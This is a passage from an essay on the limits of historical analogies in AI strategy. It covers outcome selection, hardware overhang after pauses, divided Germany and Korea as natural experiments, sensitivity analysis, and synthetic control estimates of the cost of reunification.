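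There are also few cases and many features to try. If three of the eight programmes shared a feature distributed at random, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that they were exactly the three successes. A historian who tried 50 such features would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one perfect match, and could no doubt think of a reason why it mattered. Goal and maturity have better support, because analysts had named them before 2020 and Operation Warp Speed then fitted them, but that is only one test.

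If a fixed goal matters, the U.S.-China commission should choose one of its two standards for AGI, because a programme without a settled standard is more like the energy effort than like Apollo.

### How people pick the cases they argue from

Choosing a success is close to normal practice. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) describes policy makers as starting from an intervention that worked in one place and inferring that it will probably work in another. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), of Stanford's business school, note that strategists use analogies widely at every stage of their work, although many logicians consider them a weak form of argument.

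People also tend to remember atypical examples, which makes this worse. In three studies for *The least likely of times* (2005), the psychologists Carey Morewedge, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some participants to recall an instance of a kind of event and others to recall an atypical instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event. People who knew that their example was unusual seem to have allowed for it. This evidence is indirect, because the forecasts were about feelings rather than government programmes, but it suggests that asking people who cite Apollo whether it was typical might improve their judgement.

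Irrelevant resemblances to past events can also affect a decision. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave politics students a description of an imaginary crisis, in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. He varied only details that should not have mattered. In one version, the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt; refugees fled in boxcars; and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson; refugees fled in small boats; and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state. Students who read the version that echoed the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those who read the version that echoed Vietnam.

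Those students had nothing at stake. Yuen Foong Khong's book *Analogies at War* (1992) studies the Johnson administration officials who chose in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops. Using their papers and interviews, Khong found that in private they most often compared Vietnam to the Korean War, in which American troops had saved a non-communist South from a communist North. He argues that the comparison shaped both the decision to intervene and the form of the intervention. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 after American forces advanced towards its border, so Johnson's advisers preferred gradual bombing and a war confined to the South.

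George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, told his colleagues in October 1964 that South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea a large army had openly invaded, the southern government was stable and the United Nations had authorised the defence. Ball thought a better comparison was France's own war in Vietnam, which it had lost in 1954. His colleagues read his list of differences and kept comparing Vietnam to Korea. It is hard to tell whether an analogy influenced a decision or was used to justify one already made, and some historians think officials mostly used analogies as justification. Khong's best evidence against this view is that the Korean comparison explains why the administration chose the option it did over harsher ones it was also considering.

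### Listing the cases first

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a routine for officials to follow before arguing from a past case. They should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list the likenesses and differences between the present and each past case that comes to mind. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. When a new strain appeared at an army base, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic because it had been so much worse than other flu pandemics. President Ford announced a crash programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in under three months, but the pandemic never came, and the government halted the programme in December after some recipients developed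 a rare paralysing illness.

Their routine tests the cases that people think of but does less to find the ones they overlook. Selection on the outcome biases the evidence by leaving those cases out. To find them, an analyst can first define the class in writing, such as "programmes with a deadline that a US president announced after 1940", then list every case that fits, and only then look up how each one ended.

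There is some evidence that this kind of discipline helps. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Some experts gave their unaided judgement. Others listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched its outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. The unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 46% for the structured analogies. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60%.

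The 60% may overstate what the method adds. Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experience or a good memory for cases, and the experts who had them may have known more about the conflicts and might have done better than average without any method. The rise from 32% to 46% is the fairer measure.

Later tests found smaller gains. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, a laptop subsidy for students and a programme teaching parents about internet safety. A looser version of the method, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. On average the experts could recall only one analogy, and those who recalled two or three tended to do better. Five experts who discussed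 their analogies over dinner and agreed on a joint forecast improved on unaided judgement by 54.4%, but they were a single group.

*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and a fourth author, used the same looser method on a task closer to Apollo. Business students read a disguised description of a real European mission to another planet and forecast what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. They chose from five ranges, so blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. Unaided students were right 22.6% of the time, students who listed analogies 27.3%, and groups who pooled their analogies 57.1%. But the same class did the three tasks in that order over about a week, so students had had the most time to think about the question by the time they worked in groups. Green and Armstrong, by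 contrast, had found that collaboration did not help.

Listing analogies therefore seems to help a little, and listing several probably helps more than listing one. The two later studies covered three projects in total, which is weak evidence for a general rule about forecasting.

### A search for many cases

AI strategists disagree about whether a temporary pause in AI development would backfire. Some worry that chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train far larger systems as soon as it ended, and AI capabilities would leap forward with little time for safety research. The computing power that builds up unused is called a *hardware overhang*. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, draws on several hundred graphs of technological progress rather than one well-chosen technology.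 The graphs came from 135 entries in a database of production costs and 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in sudden jumps.

The researcher looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and made no significant progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft during the pause, and the record rose very fast for two years without quite regaining its old trend. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also sped up after slow periods, but it had slowed because designers had exhausted their existing designs, not because anyone had stopped them. The researcher concluded that overhangs are at least uncommon, and that after a pause AI would more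 likely resume at its earlier pace or a slower one.

Drawing on the 21 case studies is a much better way to use history than quoting the land speed record alone, but they have weaknesses as a sample. One is that they came from a project on sudden jumps, which favours technologies with a clear first version or a record to break. AI may improve more gradually, as mobile phones did, by scaling up what already exists.

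The number of graphs is the more serious problem. An overhang is possible only if something outside a technology halts it, its main input keeps improving, and the halt then ends completely. Most of the several hundred technologies never went through this, so they provide no evidence about what happens after such a halt. The researcher looked for the shape that an overhang would leave, which is a sensible way to find an example but a poor way to estimate how often pauses lead to one. That estimate would require starting with a list of pauses.

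The researcher did try this for bans that a government later reversed, and found very few. One was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. There were no usable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. Another was the moratorium that scientists placed on some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, which strict guidelines replaced a year later. The researcher argues that governments seldom lift a ban completely, and gives this as a reason to expect no overhang in AI. If so, there may be only two or three past cases of the kind of pause people worry about.

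## Checking whether the two sides were alike: divided Germany

Listing every comparable case guards against choosing only successes, but an analyst still has to check that the treated and untreated cases were alike before the treatment. In AI strategy, this check matters most when people compare whole economic systems, usually to argue that open societies with market economies will develop and govern AI better than centrally directed ones.

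### The argument from economic systems

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, supports a version of this argument with the history of computing. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between start-ups that tried many ideas at once, while government officials directed the work in Zelenograd, the rival centre that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted on the edge of Moscow. Frey argues that the Soviet Union had enough scientists, but that its planners could only manage work that was already routine.

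He thinks central bureaucracies are good at catching up with technologies that others have invented, while decentralised economies are good at inventing new ones. He expects AI to need more invention, so he worries about party control in China and about a few dominant companies in the United States. Some of his evidence from AI is now out of date. He noted that language models still scored only about 5% on the ARC reasoning test after growing 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on a harder version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His argument therefore depends more on the historical evidence.

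In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib go further, arguing that markets and democracy are the best institutions even for a distant future with very advanced AI. They say prices gather knowledge scattered across a population, whereas Soviet planners struggled to put workers and capital to their best use, and the economy stagnated and collapsed. They consider the objection that AI could make central planning work. Computers can process far more data than a human planner, but people often can't put into words what they want or know, and reveal it only by choosing among real goods at real prices.

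Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, use a much older contrast from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europeans in the 1300s and made labour scarce. In Eastern Europe, lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger, while in Western Europe workers gained power and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves think AI may be a similar shock that magnifies small differences between institutions. But they say it is hard to predict which institutions will win, and Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, takes the opposite side, that open societies are at a disadvantage.

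Writers on AI rarely seem to mention divided Germany by name. One who does is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose mother grew up in the East and whose father grew up in the West. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued against the view that only autocracies can mobilise industry fast enough to build the largest AI data centres. He said the Cold War was a similar contest of systems and gave East and West Germany as an example. As late as 1961, the economist Paul Samuelson was predicting that the Soviet economy would outgrow the American one, though it now seems obvious that the West would win.

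Divided Germany is the textbook example behind the argument, though it is not the one usually cited. It also deserves the most careful check, because East and West Germany had been one country, while Russia and the United States already differed in almost every way before 1917.

### One people, one border, two systems

CORE Econ's *Capitalism, causation, and history's hockey stick*, a section of a free economics textbook, presents the division of Germany as a model natural experiment. Central planning in the East is the treatment, and West Germany stands in for the counterfactual. Before the Second World War, the two populations shared a language, a culture and a capitalist economy. Living standards in the two parts were the same in 1936, and firms in the eastern regions of Saxony and Thuringia led the world in cars, aircraft, chemicals and optical equipment.

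After 1950 their incomes moved apart. The figures below are approximate, in 1990 dollars per head, and the growth rates follow from them.

| Country | 1950 | 1989 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 4,000 | 18,000 | 3.9% |
| East Germany | 2,500 | 8,000 | 3.0% |
| Japan | 2,000 | 18,000 | 5.8% |
| Spain | 2,000 | 12,000 | 4.7% |

In 1958 the East German Communist Party forecast that East Germans would be better off than West Germans by 1961. In 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep its citizens from leaving. By 1989 East German income per head was about 44% of the western level. After reunification, East German workers produced about a third as much as western ones, which put their productivity somewhere between Mexico's and Chile's. The income figure is uncertain because output is hard to value without market prices, and officials may have misreported production.

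Some readers draw much stronger conclusions from this gap than others. The textbook concludes only that the split in economic institutions affected Germans' living standards between 1950 and 1990. It says explicitly that the German case does not prove that capitalism always brings fast growth or that planning always brings stagnation. In *A German lesson*, the British economist John Kay (1997) calls Germany the only controlled experiment on that scale and says the reasons for the gap were "entirely microeconomic", meaning the way each side organised its markets and industries.

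### Differences older than the border

*The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that Allied officials planned the border between East and West Germany, although people sometimes suppose that it marks where the armies happened to meet in 1945. Germans were therefore not assigned to the two systems by chance, as they would have been in an experimenter's lottery. American, British and Soviet officials agreed on the occupation zones in London in September 1944, when the fighting was still mostly outside Germany. The zones followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces almost exactly. British officials favoured this because they hoped that regional loyalties would make it harder to revive a strong German state. In 1945 American troops advanced well into the future East Germany, and then withdrew to the agreed line.

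Because the border followed old boundaries, it separated regions that already had their own histories. The three economists compared 202 counties that later became East German with 652 that later became West German, leaving out Berlin. The table gives each group's averages, and its last column gives the East-West gap for only the 59 counties that touched the later border.

| Before the war | West | East | Gap at the border (points) |
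|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar workers, share of labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% | +7.3 |
| Self-employed, 1925 | 27.3% | 18.9% | −3.9 |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% | +2.1 |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% | +2.8 |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% | +9.9 |
| Participation in Holy Communion, per 100 Protestants, 1900–10 | 55.4 | 39.1 | −18.4 |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% | +3.7 |
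| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% | +1.4 |

In 1991, East Germans were less likely than West Germans to run a business or go to church, and more likely to vote for the left. All of these differences existed in the 1920s or earlier, so attributing them to forty years of communism would overstate its effect on attitudes and habits.

One remedy is to compare only counties close to the border, on the theory that neighbouring counties are more alike. Among the 59 border counties, the gaps in the left-wing vote and the Protestant share could easily be due to chance, though with so few counties a real gap could go unnoticed. The gaps in church attendance, self-employment and working-class share remained clear.

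Pre-war differences weaken the comparison of incomes much less. In 1936 eastern factories sold 84% as much per worker as western ones, but a larger share of easterners worked in factories, and income per head in the two regions was similar. Nobody can be sure whether the remaining differences would have raised or lowered the East's growth after 1945. Its industrial workforce might have helped, while a shortage of people used to running their own firms might have held it back.

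### What the occupiers took

East and West Germany were no longer in the same position when the two states were founded in 1949. The Soviet Union took far more from its zone than the western Allies did from theirs. By one estimate that Becker and colleagues cite, reparations cost East Germans 1,065 Reichsmarks a head and West Germans 23. The dismantling of factories, which the Soviets shipped home, cost 384 Reichsmarks a head in the East and 60 in the West. Damage from the fighting was somewhat greater in the West, at 839 Reichsmarks a head compared with 686 in the East. Including occupation costs, the total was 2,784 Reichsmarks a head in the East and 1,611 in the West.

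In 1948, before much central planning had taken place in the East, its stock of industrial buildings and machines was 69% of its 1936 level, while the West's was above its 1936 level. The East therefore started well behind, which biases the comparison against central planning.

CORE Econ gives a different reason for the East's weak start. It argues that the loss of equipment and skills mattered less than the border, which cut eastern factories off from their suppliers and customers and disrupted the smaller eastern economy more than the western one. The relative importance of the two explanations is open to debate, but neither has much to do with how East German officials ran the economy afterwards.

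The war also left the East with a greater shortage of men. In October 1946 there were 74 men for every 100 women in the Soviet zone, against 79 to 84 in the three western zones. In 1939 the ratio had been 95 to 97 in all four areas. With fewer men, more women would probably have taken jobs in the East under any government, so the shortage also makes communism's effect on women's work look larger than it was.

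### The fifth who left

About 875,000 people moved from the Soviet zone to the western ones between the end of the war and 1949. Another 2.75 million left between September 1950 and December 1961, most of them before the Wall went up in August 1961. The Soviet zone had about 18 million inhabitants in 1946, so roughly a fifth of the population went west.

The fifth of East Germans who moved to the West do not appear to have been a random sample. In 1971 West German census officials asked a large sample of people about their lives in 1939. Becker and colleagues used the answers to compare 2,288 people who had moved from East to West with about 104,000 who had always lived in the West. Of the movers, 60.8% had more than basic schooling, against 39.2% of the locals. The movers were also more likely to have had white-collar jobs (30.4% against 20.3%) or to have been civil servants or self-employed.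 This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because it compares the movers with West Germans instead of with the easterners who stayed.

Because most of them settled in West Germany, their departure widened the income gap by moving skilled workers from East to West. It also distorted the comparison of attitudes, since people who disliked communism had more reason to leave. A smaller group, about half a million people, moved from West to East before 1961, and some of them were committed communists. Six of the 19 people who sat on the East German Politburo between 1949 and 1961 had been born in what became West Germany, including Erich Honecker, who led the country for most of its last two decades.

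Emigration is harder to classify than the other differences. Many people left because of the regime, so the loss of their skills was one of its effects, and an analyst who subtracts that loss will understate the harm communism did. But an analyst who wants to know whether planners allocate steel and labour worse than markets do has to subtract it, because a planned economy could in principle keep its engineers.

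The East eventually rebuilt its skills. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) notes that the ruling party reacted to the exodus by training engineers and scientists. It also reports that by 1990 a larger share of East Germans than of West Germans worked in research and development, and that East Germans had more education on average. The lost fifth therefore explains less about the 1980s than about the 1950s. This recovery also fits Frey's point that a shortage of scientists did not hold the Soviet Union back.

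### Two sides that kept affecting each other

A controlled experiment also requires that the treatment on one side does not reach the other. In Germany it spread through emigration and through espionage, which worked in the East's favour. In the 1970s and 1980s East German spies collected technical documents from western companies and passed them to firms at home. In *When Knowledge Crosses Borders* (2026), the economists Albrecht Glitz, Adrian Lerche and Lukas Mergele trace this material to the firms that received it and estimate that it raised East German GDP at the end of the 1980s by 7.4%. By that estimate, East German income per head in 1989 would have been about 41% of the western level without the espionage, instead of 44%.

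The comparison was thus never between a purely untreated West Germany and a purely planned East Germany. The stolen knowledge came from companies that competed in open markets, so the East German economy partly benefited from the system it was supposed to be compared with. Unlike most of the other biases, this one makes planning look better than it was.

### Five causes in one treatment

Even if the border had been perfectly random, nobody could tell apart the effects of a *compound treatment*, meaning several causes that arrived together. From 1945 East Germans got central planning, a one-party dictatorship, the removal of their factories and a trading system centred on the Soviet Union. They did not get Marshall aid, the American money that helped rebuild Western Europe from 1948. A Hoover Institution essay on East Germany and the Economics Observatory's *Germany’s reunification* both mention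 several of these together when explaining why the East fell behind.

The gap between the two incomes in 1989 is a single number, the sum of five contributions. It would be the same whether planning accounted for nine-tenths of it, or for three-tenths with the rest due to isolation and dismantling. Kay may well be right that industrial organisation was the main cause, but the German comparison cannot show this. He would need evidence from elsewhere, such as planned economies that traded freely or market economies under dictatorships.

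The removal of factories had declined by the early 1950s and Marshall aid ended in 1952, yet the East kept falling further behind for almost forty years. An early loss can persist, but it does not explain a widening gap well. Reduced trade is a stronger candidate. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (2024) estimates that the Cold War halved trade between the two blocs, and that the Eastern bloc's losses from isolation grew towards the end of the period. Isolation therefore fits the timing of the gap about as well as central planning does.

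Whether a cause counts as a confounder or as part of the treatment depends on the claim. Dismantling and trade isolation are part of the treatment if the claim is that Soviet domination made East Germans poorer, but they are confounders if the claim is that central planning did. The argument about AI rests on the narrower claim about central planning, because people who want governments to leave AI to competing firms are arguing only against state direction.

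Comparisons of today's AI industries have the same weakness. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He also says that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity, that its labs can earn far more revenue, and that many Chinese researchers have moved there to work. Anyone who credits the lead to political openness has to separate the effect of openness from the effects of computing capacity and revenue. The researchers who moved also widen the gap by strengthening American labs and weakening Chinese ones, much as East German emigrants strengthened the West and weakened the East.

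### The reply from Korea

Defenders of the German comparison can also point to Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, when American and Soviet forces split it along the 38th parallel. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson make it their leading example in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005). The two halves had very similar histories and cultures, and about the same income per head at the time of the split. By 2000 income per head was about $16,100 in South Korea and $1,000 in North Korea.

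An initial shortage of industry can't explain why the communist side lost in both Germany and Korea. A sceptic can say that East Germany lost because it started with less industry after the Soviet dismantling. But the Japanese had built most of Korea's heavy industry and power stations in the North, while the South was mainly farmland. By the sceptic's reasoning the North should have won, yet it lost by much more than East Germany did.

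Other confounders bias the comparison in the same direction in both Germany and Korea. The United States gave large amounts of aid to the non-communist side, many people fled to it, and the communist side traded mainly with its allies. Korea also had a devastating war between 1950 and 1953. Because the Cold War produced both partitions, they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

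West Germany combined private ownership with democracy, but South Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of the period until 1987, and its government steered bank loans to industries it had chosen. The scholars Geddes criticised had been misled by fast-growing countries with tight control over workers, and South Korea was one of them. Its success can therefore count in favour of private ownership and export markets, but hardly in favour of democracy or of governments keeping out of industry. This makes Korea an awkward second example for an argument that "open societies" will do better at AI.

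### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

Biases that would erase a small gap may leave most of a large one. A *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The best-known early example answered some statisticians who thought that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking did not cause lung cancer, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

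We can roughly apply the same reasoning to Germany, using the income figures above. East Germany reached about $8,000 a head in 1989 and West Germany $18,000. If the two sides were alike in every other way, the East would have reached $18,000 without communism, so communism cost it 56% of its potential income.

Suppose that communism caused none of the 1950 income gap, and that East Germany could never have closed any of it. This assumption allows for pre-war differences, war damage, reparations and the split itself. East German income was 62.5% of West German income in 1950, so without communism it would have been 62.5% of the West's $18,000 in 1989, or $11,250. Actual East German income was 29% lower.

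If a person with more than basic schooling produced twice as much as a person without it, and East Germans before the war were as well schooled as West Germans, then the people who left East Germany were on average 16% more productive than the population they came from. Losing these emigrants, a fifth of the population, lowers the average output of those who remained by about 4%. That reduces the expected income to about $10,800, which still leaves a shortfall of 26%.

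For emigration alone to explain the income gap that remains after accounting for the 1950 gap, the people who left would have to have been about twice as productive as the average East German, and the schooling figures don't suggest that. Any other hidden handicap would have to be just as large, so that removing it would have raised East German income by about 35%, whereas two decades of stolen western technology raised it by 7.4%.

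| What is assumed about the East without communism | Expected income, 1989 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the West | $18,000 | 56% |
| Never closes the 1950 gap | $11,250 | 29% |
| Never closes the 1950 gap and loses skilled emigrants | $10,800 | 26% |

This is a rough calculation, and its assumptions err in both directions. Poorer economies often catch up, as Japan and Spain did after 1950, so the East would probably have closed part of the gap. Soviet control also began in 1945, so communism caused some of the 1950 gap. Both points mean the last two figures are too low. But the loss of young, educated people might have slowed growth for decades, which a one-off loss of 4% doesn't capture.

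The calculation treats communism as a single treatment, but that treatment included trade isolation, which might account for a good part of the remaining 26%. No sensitivity analysis can separate the effects of a treatment's parts, however large the total effect.

The same reasoning would have failed if East Germany had reached 60% of western income in 1989 instead of 44%, because the 1950 gap and emigration could then have explained the entire 1989 gap.

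### Which claims survive

The claim that the communist package greatly reduced East German output still holds. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann reject the idea that Germany is a clean natural experiment, but they answer "certainly yes" when they ask whether communism had an effect. On the assumptions above, it cost East Germans between a quarter and just over half of the income they would otherwise have had.

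Claims about lasting effects on attitudes are weaker, because the gaps are smaller and many of them existed before the division. In 2009, for example, births outside marriage made up 58.1% of births in eastern Germany and 26.5% in western Germany. If the 3.3-point gap of 1937 had persisted, it would explain about a tenth of the modern gap. If the East had instead kept the same ratio to the West as in 1937, about 1.5 to 1, the old difference would explain about two-fifths. The figures don't show which projection is better.

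Researchers have found stronger evidence on attitudes by comparing East Germans with each other. One study that Becker and colleagues review uses the cut-off dates for starting school, which meant that children born a few weeks apart spent different numbers of years in East German schools. An extra year of socialist schooling made children less likely to get a degree later. The older differences between the regions can't explain this, since both groups grew up in the East. Another study found that people who had lived longer under communism were more opposed to immigration. These findings are narrower than the claim that communism reshaped how a whole people thinks, but much better supported.

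The slow recovery of the East after 1990 fits both readings. Tageblatt's *Ostdeutschland holt wirtschaftlich seit fünf Jahren nicht mehr auf* (2026) reports a finding by the German Economic Institute that the eastern economy has been stuck at just under 80% of the western level for five years. This is despite decades of large transfers from the West. Many economists had expected the end of central planning to be enough for the East to catch up. Communism may have left lasting damage, but some of the gap may come from older regional differences, from the people who left, or from decisions made during reunification, such as exchanging East German marks for western ones at one to one.

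The weakest claims are about single institutions, such as the argument that market competition will beat state direction in AI. Frey's more careful version, in which central bureaucracies are good at catching up, does not fit the German figures well either. On that view, East Germany should have done well in its first decades, when it was poorer than the West and had western technology to copy. Instead it grew more slowly than West Germany, and more slowly than Spain, which was a dictatorship until 1975 but introduced market reforms in 1959. Trade isolation and lost factories might explain the difference. Frey's rule could then still be right, but the German case would not be evidence for it.

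## Estimating what would have happened from other cases: German reunification

The comparison between the two Germanies has only one untreated country, West Germany. If West Germany grew unusually fast after 1950 for unrelated reasons, the comparison overstates the harm communism did, and this can't be detected from the two countries' figures alone. Economists studying a single treated country therefore look for many untreated ones. A mixture of several may match the treated country better than any one neighbour, and the differences among them show how far countries diverge without treatment.

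### Why millions of residents are still one case

A common way to estimate an effect is to take the change in the treated group and subtract the change in the untreated group over the same years. Economists call this *difference in differences*. The result contains more than the effect:

> estimate = effect + difference between the two groups' shocks + sampling noise

A shock here is anything that affects a whole group at once, such as a bank failure or a good year for exports. Interviewing more people reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from shocks, because everyone in a country lives through the same ones.

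Suppose researchers survey incomes in two countries before and after a reform in one of them. Incomes vary by about $10,000 from person to person, and shocks push each country's average up or down by about $300 at each survey. With 10,000 people in every survey, the estimate of the reform's effect will typically be wrong by about $630, and increasing that to a million people only reduces the typical error to about $600. An analyst who treated the million people as separate pieces of evidence would report a typical error of only $20, and might report a $100 effect that is probably due to shocks.

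Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang analysed this problem in a 2007 paper on comparisons with few groups. The extreme case is two groups and one change. If income in the treated country falls by $1,000 relative to the other, the figures would be identical whether the treatment caused the fall or had no effect and a banking crisis caused it. In 2011 Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber described a partial solution for studies with few treated groups and many untreated ones. Changes in the untreated groups show how large shocks usually are, so researchers can at least check whether the change in the treated group is unusual. But adding untreated groups doesn't remove the treated group's own shock from the estimate.

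### A West Germany made from other countries

The best-known study of this kind estimates how reunification in 1990 affected incomes in West Germany, not how socialism affected the East. West Germany is the treated country, and the treatment is taking in a much poorer neighbour. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, a draft of their 2015 article, also considered estimating the effect on East Germany, but decided against it because they doubted the quality of the official East German statistics.

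Their method builds a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of untreated cases that imitates the treated case before the treatment. They number West Germany 1 and the 16 comparison countries 2 to 17, all of them members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. If Y is income per head, the estimated effect in year t is

> Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w₁₇Y₁₇ₜ)

The weights w lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The term in brackets is the counterfactual, an estimate of what West Germans would have earned without reunification.

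Two of the countries are enough to show how the mixing works. West German income per head averaged $15,809 in 1981–90. Austria's average was $14,817, too low for Austria alone to stand in for West Germany, and the American average was about $18,000. A mixture of 76% Austria and 24% United States comes to $15,581, which is much closer to the West German figure.

Income is only one of six characteristics that the mixture has to match. A computer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

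> v₁(gap in characteristic 1)² + v₂(gap in characteristic 2)² + … + v₆(gap in characteristic 6)²

Each v is the importance of one characteristic. In the published version, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller set the v's by *cross-validation*. They built mixtures from 1971–80 data, chose the v's whose mixture most accurately predicted West German income in 1981–90, and then used those v's to build the final mixture. The final mixture was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, and the other 11 countries had zero weight.

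The table shows how well it matched. Its last column is the population-weighted average of the 16 countries, which the three miscalculated in 2015 and corrected in their *Erratum* (2025).

| 1980s average | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | 16 comparison countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $15,808.9 | $15,802.2 | $15,037.8 |
| Trade as a share of GDP | 56.8% | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Inflation | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
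| Industry's share of output | 34.5% | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| Adults with secondary schooling | 55.5% | 55.2% | 44.4% |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 27.0% | 27.0% | 25.7% |

Synthetic West Germany's income per person was within $7 of the real country's, while the average of the 16 countries was $771 too low. This match is close partly because the computer chose the weights to produce it. Better evidence is that the two incomes stay close from 1960 until reunification, although the weights are based on data from the 1970s and 1980s.

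Regression, the more usual tool, also compares West Germany with a weighted average of other countries, but it allows negative weights. On the same data, it gives Greece a weight of −0.09 and Portugal −0.08, so a fall in Greek or Portuguese income would raise the estimate of West Germany's income without reunification. Synthetic control doesn't allow negative weights, and readers can also see which countries the estimate depends on and argue about them.

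For about two years after reunification, West Germany did slightly better than its synthetic version, probably because East Germans were buying western goods, but then it fell behind. By the published estimate, reunification cost West Germans an average of about $1,600 per person per year from 1990 to 2003, or 8% of their 1990 income. In 2003, synthetic West Germany was about 12% richer than the real one.

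In the 2011 draft, the estimated loss was about $1,400 a year, or 7%, and the gap in 2003 was 11%. The draft used the same method and gave weight to the same five countries, but it included Canada in the comparison pool and used a different rule to choose the v's. Switzerland had the second-largest weight in the draft, while the United States has the second-largest in the published version. Fairly small choices by the same three people therefore changed the average loss by about a seventh.

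Both versions assume that reunification did not affect the comparison countries. Abadie and colleagues thought it might have hurt them, in which case the true loss was larger than their estimate. But Austria makes up 42% of the mixture and bordered Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which opened to western trade at about the same time. If Austria gained from that, the estimated loss is too large.

### Placebo tests and their ceiling

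An estimated effect of 12% is weak evidence if the same method finds similar effects where there was no reunification. A *placebo test* checks this by applying the method to a false date or an untreated country.

"Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method" also tests the method with a false date, treating reunification as if it had happened in 1975. West Germany's actual and synthetic GDP per capita stayed close until 1990, so the later gap is probably not just the error that comes from forecasting that far ahead.

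They also pretended that each of the 16 other countries had been through reunification in 1990, and built a synthetic version of each. In the draft, Switzerland, New Zealand and Greece showed losses as large as West Germany's or larger, but their synthetic versions had fitted badly even before 1990. Switzerland was the richest country in the sample for most of that time, and no average of poorer countries can match it, so its synthetic version was 100% United States.

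To allow for this, they divided the typical gap between each country and its synthetic version after 1990 by the typical gap before 1990. A country whose synthetic version fitted poorly all along gets a low ratio even if its later gap is large. West Germany had the highest ratio of the 17 countries.

The chance of randomly picking the country with the highest ratio from the 17 is 1 in 17, or 0.059. This is the study's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect. The usual interpretation assumes that the treatment was assigned at random. Reunification was not, so here the p-value only measures how unusual West Germany was among these countries.

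This p-value of 0.059 is also the lowest the test can give with 16 comparison countries. The minimum for J comparison cases is 1/(J + 1), however large the effect, so the p-value would have been the same if reunification had halved West German incomes. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison countries, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The OECD had only 24 members in 1990, including West Germany, so a study using all of them could not have produced a p-value below 0.042.

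Researchers also cannot simply add every available country. The draft left out Luxembourg and Iceland as too small and unusual, Turkey as too poor, and Ireland, Finland and Sweden because they had their own economic upheavals in the 1990s. The 2015 version also left out Canada. Including Ireland, Finland and Sweden did not change the draft's estimate of the loss, because all three got a weight of zero. Canada also got a weight of zero in the draft.

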